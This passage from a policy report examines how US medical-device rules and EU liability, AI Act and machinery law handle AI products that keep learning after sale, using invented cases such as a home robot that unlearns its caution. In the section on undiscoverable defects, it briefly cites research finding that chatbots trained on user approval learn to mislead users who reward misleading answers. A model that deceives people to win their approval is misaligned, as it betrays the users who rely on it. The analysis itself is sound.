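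The manufacturer doesn't choose each user's baseline rate, but it knows which numbers can change and can test the system at their extreme values. It could simulate a small child whose rate is too high, or an adult whose recent illness has temporarily raised the rate. This is far easier than predicting how retraining might change millions of weights.

In the main US trial, published in *Diabetes Care* in 2021, 235 people with type 1 diabetes completed three months on the system. Children spent 3.7 more hours a day in the recommended glucose range than during two weeks on their usual treatment, a gain of 15.6 percentage points. Adolescents and adults gained 2.2 hours, or 9.3 points. The trial had no separate control group, so some of the gain may have come from extra attention. Because the trial tested the system as a whole, it does not show how much the adaptation contributed.

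In late 2023 Insulet corrected a serious fault in a different part of the product, the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, which could lose a decimal point when a user changed a dose by hand. Someone who typed ".5" for half a unit could get five units, and an overdose of insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The limits on automatic delivery did not prevent this, because the user appeared to have asked for the larger dose.

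### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) looked for recalls of all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled, with 182 recall events among them. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so a single fault that affected several devices could count several times.

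Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage could overstate how concentrated recalls are in the first year, because a device cleared in early 2024 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, put the share of devices with at least one recall at 3.4% after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore about twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two.

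Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the clinical specialty and the period of clearance. Validation could mean a test on existing patient data or a prospective trial, which follows new patients. The link doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall and accounted for 91.8% of recall events. These companies may rush products to market, as the researchers suggest, but they may also be better at finding and reporting faults.

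Healthcare Brew (2025) quotes a spokesperson for the US health department, FDA's parent body, as saying it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. The spokesperson did not identify an error in them.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence for the link between validation and recalls. It examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. Half of these recalls came within 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the rate of recall of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could also be lower. The researchers conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The estimated ratio for incorrect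 use of a device was higher, at 3.33, with similar uncertainty. If that link is real, better models alone will not prevent recalls linked to incorrect use, just as Tesla could not solve the problem of inattentive drivers by improving its steering software.

Neither study traced a recall to learning in use or to drift, but their methods could easily have missed one. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by the causes that manufacturers gave, and their five categories included neither learning nor drift. The closest was "postmarket changes", which seems to cover only two of the 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109, and a model that had become less accurate as patients changed would probably be counted among these. The study also left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so it would miss drift that a company noticed and corrected in such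 an update.

There is more evidence about changes that companies made themselves. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence*, another study of recalls, found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls of AI devices. An advance plan could reduce such recalls if it led to better testing, or increase them if it led to more updates.

### FDA's questions about performance in use

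FDA has acknowledged that it needs better ways to detect drift. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how devices will perform as patients and clinical practice change. FDA asked hospitals and companies what they measure, where they get the data, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond when performance declines. It particularly wanted to hear about methods already in use on a large scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

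The request did not propose a rule, and a year later FDA was still asking questions. On 18 August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and write its own answers. The paper states that it is not draft guidance and does not change policy.

The paper goes further than the 2025 request in one respect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. To monitor a device, a company might repeat its benchmark tests at intervals or have clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. FDA also asks who should do the monitoring, which manufacturers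 could share with hospitals and professional bodies.

FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to a general-purpose model when their device is built on one from a different company. If the developer updates the model, the device may change even though its manufacturer has done nothing. An advance plan can cover the manufacturer's own retraining, but changes that another company has not yet decided to make are much harder to describe. FDA suggests that model developers could give it confidential information to use when reviewing devices built on their models.

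Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) notes that the discussion paper no longer uses FDA's earlier distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms. Dropping the distinction seems sensible, since fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. According to the article, the approach FDA describes would almost certainly require new legislation.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments, and that their advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson,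 director of FDA's digital health centre, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance. By early December 2026, neither the request nor the discussion paper appeared to have led to a new monitoring requirement.

FDA has meanwhile relaxed some of its rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes January guidance that lets more software for clinicians avoid regulation as a medical device, or at least avoid enforcement. The day after issuing it, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. A product outside device regulation needs no advance plan, because FDA does not review its changes.

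### Faster corrections and weak evidence

The case for advance plans is strongest when a company has found a fault and knows how to test the repair. Suppose 200 hospitals with 30 intensive-care beds each use the invented alarm, and Update A has passed its tests. During a further 90 days of review, or 540,000 patient-days, the old version would raise 27,000 false alarms that Update A would have avoided. Staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, so the delay puts patients at risk.

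Critics are more concerned about the evidence for the original device. Optometry Times (2025) reports that Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the JAMA Health Forum study, wants companies either to test devices on people before sale or to receive approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the devices work. Under the alarm's plan, for example, an update passes if it is nearly as sensitive as the original and raises fewer false alarms. If the company tested the original only on old records, every update could pass without anyone learning whether the alarm helps patients.

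FDA also sees less of what happens under a plan. The company keeps its test results in its own records, and FDA does not intend to re-examine whether each planned change was adequate. If the company later applies for some other change, it should summarise the updates made since authorisation. Until then, if the company has updated the labelling properly, a hospital may know more about a new version than FDA does.

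Approvals that expire would address the critics' concern without delaying repairs. The company could release Update A as soon as it passed, but would have to show within, say, two years that the alarm improved care in ordinary use. A small company that could not pay for such a study might withdraw a useful device. FDA could reduce the cost by requiring less evidence for devices whose errors are easy to notice and correct.

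The proposal to accept more uncertainty before sale depends on monitoring that many hospitals are not yet equipped to do. If FDA relaxed its review before working out the monitoring, patients would face the extra risk immediately, and nobody could say when the promised evidence would arrive.

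## European liability and safety law for products that keep learning

Regulators such as the FDA decide whether a learning product may be sold. Product liability law applies later, when someone hurt by the product seeks compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 liability rules, which did not mention products that keep learning.

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, and the old rules cover only products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of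 the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Member states must bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026. If a state missed the deadline, victims there would have to sue under the old national law, because under settled EU case law a person cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Courts would read the old law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed.

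### Which products and which harm

The directive lists software as a product. This applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, according to the recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the same law shortly before signature. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

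Neither information nor a service as such counts as a product, so chatbots are hard to classify. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who mainly uses the software. If customers use it as a tool, the company supplies a product, but if the company uses it to deliver something else, it supplies a service. The institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, considers a companion chatbot clearly a product, but expects the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question. Some services count as part of a product, including the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. This rule would help a European family in the Paxsons' position.

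The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and purely financial loss. A family could therefore claim if a defective chatbot caused someone a recognised mental illness. The shop whose search box let an attacker copy its customer records would probably get nothing, no matter how insecure Composer's code was.

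### Control without foresight

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control in either of two cases. The first is when it changes the product itself or agrees to a change by someone else. The second is when it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

Under the update test, a manufacturer can have control of a product without knowing what it has learned. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 home robots, each of which retrains itself every night on its owner's corrections and sends nothing back. The company doesn't know what any of them has learned, but all 100,000 are within its control because it could send them a new program tonight, even if it has never sent an update before. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 19 that control continues for as long as the manufacturer keeps this ability.

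A manufacturer can therefore keep legal control of a product long after it can no longer predict what the product will learn. There is a reasonable case for this, since the company can still switch off the learning, restore the original weights or lower the top speed of every robot at once. Legal control thus depends on the ability to undo a change, which is only one of the four abilities that a manufacturer needs in practice. But an update channel is of little use to a company that has not noticed the harm and so does not know what to send.

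Courts usually judge whether a product was safe enough as of the day it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, under Article 7(2)(e) they judge it as of the day control ended. A robot that can still receive updates when it injures someone is still under the manufacturer's control, so a court can consider everything the robot has learned.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Recital 50 names machine-learning algorithms, so a company cannot blame others for what its robot learned.

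The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. But a company that could have sent a necessary safety update and did not can be liable, just as if it had sent a bad one. It is not liable for a missing update if it sent the update and the owner refused to install it, since installation is then outside the company's control.

### When learning makes a product defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must consider the effect of any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features, but the article does not specify whether that effect counts for or against finding a defect. A manufacturer could argue that people expect a learning robot to pick up its owner's habits, good and bad. The victim could answer that people expect the robot to become more useful without becoming more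 dangerous.

Under Recital 32, which favours the victim, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Article 7 still requires a defect, although the recital, taken literally, would make the company pay for every injury from unexpected behaviour. If a robot invents an odd but careful route to the kitchen and somebody looking at her phone trips over it, the behaviour is unexpected, but the robot may still be as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. A narrower reading fits both texts, in which unpredictability does not excuse the manufacturer when the product was not safe enough.

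Courts then need a standard for "safe enough". *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) reports two proposals from other legal scholars. Under the first, a court would compare the product with a person doing the same job and decide whether learning substantially reduces the risk. Under the second, it would decide whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the harm with a reasonable alternative. The comparison with a person makes sense for driving, where accident statistics exist. For a robot that carries laundry, a court would find it much easier to decide whether the company could have set a maximum speed that learning could not change.

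Under Recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability for an unsafe design by listing every conceivable side effect, so a leaflet warning that the product may develop unexpected behaviour would do little to protect the manufacturer.

Article 7(2)(g) includes recalls and other safety interventions among the circumstances that courts must consider. A recall is evidence, but under recital 34 it creates no presumption of a defect. Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective either. This seems the right balance for companies that update often, because if every rollback counted as proof of a defect, a company with doubts about its latest version would have a reason to leave it running.

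### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance does not count.

For learning systems, the defence is probably narrower than it looks. When a robot learns a bad habit, the defect is usually that it was able to learn habits of that kind, even if the company could not have foreseen that particular habit in that particular robot. Research has documented many such habits. In 2024 Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that chatbots trained on user approval can learn to mislead the few users who reward misleading answers. A company that trains a chatbot this way in 2027 could hardly argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

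The period of control extends the time during which new knowledge counts against the manufacturer. Suppose a robot goes on sale in January 2027 with a fault that no existing test could reveal, and researchers publish a test that can reveal it in March 2029.

| Date of the accident | Maker can send updates | Maker lost control at the sale |
|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Defence available | Defence available |
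| June 2030 | Defence lost | Defence available |

The table is based on a strict reading of Article 11(1)(e), which is ambiguous. The article refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a manufacturer might claim the right to choose the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout that period. On that reading, a company that can update its product has to keep up with research for as long as it can send updates.

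Member states may also restrict the defence. Under Article 18, a state whose law already holds companies liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce such a rule for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. A manufacturer could therefore be able to use the defence in some member states but not others for the same robot.

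### Proving what a robot had learned

The injured person usually has no access to the weights, the logs or the company's tests. If she shows that her claim is plausible, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. That evidence can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose.

Under Article 10, the court then presumes a defect if the company withheld the evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or the product obviously malfunctioned. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but it is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

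When a product keeps learning, the evidence of what caused an accident can be lost. If a robot overwrote its weights the night after the accident, the company cannot disclose the version that caused it, and is arguably not withholding anything. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. The company could not easily rebut that presumption without the missing version, so it has a good reason to keep checkpoints.

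Courts can also find a product defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. This works well for products like kettles, but learning robots from the same series may each have learned something different after the sale, so it works for them only if the fault lies in something they still share, such as the learning procedure.

### One robot, three versions

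Imagine a home robot that fetches and carries. When it is new, it slows to walking pace near people. Its owner lives alone and presses "faster" whenever it slows down. Over five months it learns not to slow down in the hallway. A visitor steps out of the bathroom, the robot knocks her over, and she breaks her hip. The table compares three versions of the case.

| | Maker can send updates | Learns locally, no update channel | Refurbisher replaced the software and resold it |
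|---|---|---|---|
| Who has legal control at the accident | The maker | Probably nobody | The refurbisher, if it can send updates |
| Can the maker argue that the defect arose later? | No | Yes, but the learning design dates from the sale | Yes, for the replaced software |
| The ten-year limit runs from | The first sale | The first sale | The resale |
| The visitor's best claim is against | The maker | The maker | The refurbisher |

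In the update version, the maker's ignorance of the hallway habit does not help it. The court can judge the robot as it was on the day of the accident, so the maker cannot argue that the defect came later. The maker can still argue that the robot was safe enough, but it would have to explain why a button meant for convenience could gradually reduce a safety distance.

If the robot has no update channel, the maker can argue more strongly that its control ended at the sale. The visitor might reply that the maker consented to the change by supplying the button the owner used to make it. The directive does not settle this. Under Recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent, but that recital concerns add-ons from other companies. The visitor may not need the argument, because the robot could already unlearn its caution when it left the factory. If that ability was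 the defect, it existed at the sale, and the maker remains liable.

Cutting the update channel would therefore give a manufacturer only limited protection. The undiscoverable-defect defence would have an earlier cut-off, and the manufacturer would not face claims about missing updates. But it would still be liable for a dangerous learning design and could no longer repair that design before the next accident.

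A company that buys used robots, installs its own control software so that they can also help people out of chairs, and resells them has very likely made a substantial modification. If no more specific safety rule sets the threshold, Article 4(18) requires a change to performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, together with a new or greater hazard. Because the company modified the robots outside the original manufacturer's control and then resold them, Article 8(2) treats the company as their manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not modified, such as a faulty brake.

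The original maker may still be liable. If it had licensed the refurbisher to install the software, the change would count as within its control, and the visitor could sue both companies for the full amount. The maker's position is less clear if it never agreed to the change but can still send updates to the modified robot. On the wording of Article 4(5), that ability alone is control, although holding the maker responsible for software it had never seen seems harsh. A hobbyist who modifies a robot at home does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), which applies only to those who then supply the product or put it into service commercially.

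The owner's part in training the robot does not reduce the visitor's compensation, because under Article 13 a company's liability stays the same when a third party contributed to the harm. If the robot had injured the owner herself, the court could have reduced her compensation for her own fault, such as carelessly ignoring a safety update.

### Who could have prevented the accident

Economists who study liability law use "control" differently. They think the law should place liability on whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, and should consider how well each side understands that risk. The ability to send an update matters only to the extent that it helps prevent accidents.

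To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose one robot in 10,000 injures someone each year, at an average cost of €40,000, or €4 per robot. A fixed speed limit near people costs the maker €1 per robot per year and prevents nine accidents in ten, which saves €3.60. To get the same result, an owner would have to supervise the robot for five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year. The maker should therefore bear the liability. The remaining 40 cents in injury costs would go into the price, so buyers would pay for a risk they cannot judge themselves.

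For ordinary products, this economic reasoning often favours different liability rules for different types of defect. A customer can do nothing about a badly welded joint, so the maker should pay for the harm even if it was careful. Where a product's design is reasonable, the customer may be the one who can easily avoid an accident, as a driver can by keeping to the speed limit. This division works less well for learning systems, because the user gives up control that the maker does not fully gain. Economists then favour sharing responsibility, with the maker answering for design, testing and later updates, and the user for choosing to use the system and supervising it where needed.

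The directive is consistent with this argument for makers but has no equivalent rule for users. A careless owner may be liable to the visitor under national law, but the directive makes only businesses liable. The directive and the economic argument also differ when a company can send updates but cannot see what its robots learn. Under the economic argument, the company's liability would depend on whether it could have found out at a reasonable cost. The directive treats the company as having control either way. This may still lead to the right result, because liability gives the company a reason to find out what its robots learn. It could do so by having each robot test itself and report only the score, as with the mushroom app.

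If liability makes a robot more expensive, people may keep doing a job in a more dangerous way. A court would make this more likely if it compared the robot only with a perfect robot.

### A ten-year limit on a changing product

Under Article 17, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on sale, unless the injured person has already gone to court. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

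Izquierdo Grau argues that this suits learning products badly. If the home robot went on sale in March 2027, learned its hallway habit in 2036 and hit the visitor in April 2037, she would be too late to claim, even if the manufacturer had sent an update the week before. Izquierdo Grau regards control as the decisive reason for holding manufacturers liable, since it lets them correct what a product has learned, and proposes starting the period when the product leaves their control.

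The proposal makes sense as policy. The legislators justify the limit on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise, but this reason is weaker when the maker is still changing the product. The proposal is hard to defend as a reading of the present law, though, because under Article 17 the ten years run from the date of sale. According to Izquierdo Grau, the legislators also did not adopt a European Law Institute proposal to lift the limit for damage from machine learning unless the manufacturer could show that the defect was there from the start. If the period began only when a product left its maker's control, it might not begin for a chatbot on the maker's servers until the company shut it down.

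Izquierdo Grau also concedes that most such products will be obsolete within ten years. The limit is more likely to matter for a car, a lift or a hospital system than for a phone app.

Learning alone can restart the period. Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the modified product dates from the moment of the change. But where no specific safety rule applies, a change counts only if the maker did not foresee it in the original risk assessment. If the maker had written in 2027 that owners might teach the robot to move faster, the hallway habit would not restart the period, and the visitor would be worse off than if the maker had overlooked the danger. She would also have to show when the change took place, which is difficult when a robot gains a little speed every night.

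### Generative models and learning products

Izquierdo Grau's other main claim is that Article 7(2)(c) should apply to generative AI, because these systems keep learning from their surroundings. In this account, non-generative systems cannot change their characteristics after sale and resemble ordinary pre-programmed software.

The examples in earlier sections do not fit this division.

| | Weights or settings stay fixed in use | Product changes through use or retraining |
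|---|---|---|
| Generative | Most leading chatbots, apart from memory | Cursor's Composer |
| Not generative | A frozen sepsis model | The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, a retrained mortality model |

A chatbot can write a different poem every time without learning anything, while the Omnipod 5 insulin pump adapts to its user without generating any text. If a court limited the provision to generative AI, it would ignore learning in a case about the pump, even though it would consider it in a case about a chatbot that no longer learns.

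The article's wording does not require this, as it refers to "any ability" to continue to learn. EU law also separates the two ideas elsewhere. The list of AI types that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds to the AI Act has one code for systems that learn from their environment and another for generative systems.

Izquierdo Grau is right to want to separate products that change after sale from products that do not, and the article makes that distinction. A court can apply it by asking what changed in the product after the sale, and how. A chatbot with fixed weights and a growing memory of its user might well qualify as a product that changes, since it acquires something new.

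Izquierdo Grau's classification of what can go wrong is more useful. A learning product can learn from wrong or outdated data, choose badly among several possible actions, or perform a newly learned function poorly. The manufacturer can correct the data in the first case, the decision procedure in the second, and the limits on new functions in the third.

### The AI Act's rules for systems that learn

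Liability law makes companies pay for accidents but does not tell them how to build a safe product. The EU's AI Act does so for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant is usually not high-risk, so the rules below would not have applied to Tay, the flattering GPT-4o or Composer.

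Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and to address any that remain. It also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act describes feedback loops as possibly biased outputs that influence the input for future operations. This description fits the mushroom app, whose wrong answers come back as users' confirmations. It fits less well when a hospital alert's accurate predictions look wrong because the alert saved the patients, since the output was not biased. A sensible regulator would include that case, but a vendor could dispute it.

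Under Article 43, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the company set them out at the first assessment and recorded them in its technical documents. This resembles the American change plan for medical devices, but for many high-risk uses outside regulated products, the company carries out the assessment itself, so its plan does not need outside approval.

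The planned changes also matter in a liability case because the directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. If the AI Act's definition applies, a change that the company properly planned needs no new assessment and does not restart the ten-year period. Unplanned drift may require a new assessment and restart the period if it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

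Under Article 72, which covers post-market monitoring, the company must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the requirements. If the product learns on the device and sends no data back, the company would have to get the data elsewhere, such as from the business using the product. An injured person could later ask a court to order disclosure of the records, which could help their case.

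### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The European Parliament and Council postponed most of these duties in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the main high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
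| AI in machinery | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars | Through vehicle law, not directly under the Act |

Article 15 is in the part of the Act that was postponed. Articles 43 and 72 are not, but they concern only high-risk systems and so have little practical effect before that part's new start dates. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. It will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

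For a year or more, the new liability rules will apply to products that do not yet have to follow the AI Act's rules on learning. During that period, a victim can still prove a defect, but cannot rely on a breach of Article 15 to have one presumed.

A company that puts at least one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. This rule is hard to apply to a learning system, because its maker could argue that the design is the learning procedure, which has stayed the same even though the weights are now quite different. On that argument, a system first sold in November 2027 could keep learning for years without meeting Article 15, and the amendment does not address the point. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

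### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about learning. It uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" for machines whose behaviour or logic changes through machine learning. It excludes many household appliances, so it may not cover the home robot, but it would cover a similar robot in a warehouse.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine is meant to evolve after sale. The manufacturer must design the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and permitted movement space. It must also set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if this could create a hazard. The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data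 for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

These rules work much like the limits on the Omnipod 5. The manufacturer has to decide what the machine must never be able to learn, but does not have to predict what it will learn. In the home robot, the walking pace near people would have been such a limit, and pressing "faster" would have changed its speed only in an empty hallway. The requirement that someone can always correct the machine also makes it harder to sell a learning robot and then abandon it, although a reset button could meet the requirement instead of an update channel.

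The Digital Omnibus removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including some on monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the main rules are the regulation's own provisions on self-evolving behaviour. These provisions also affect liability. If a warehouse robot injures a worker and its maker did not equip it to record safety decisions as required, recital 46 of the liability directive indicates that the court should presume the robot defective.
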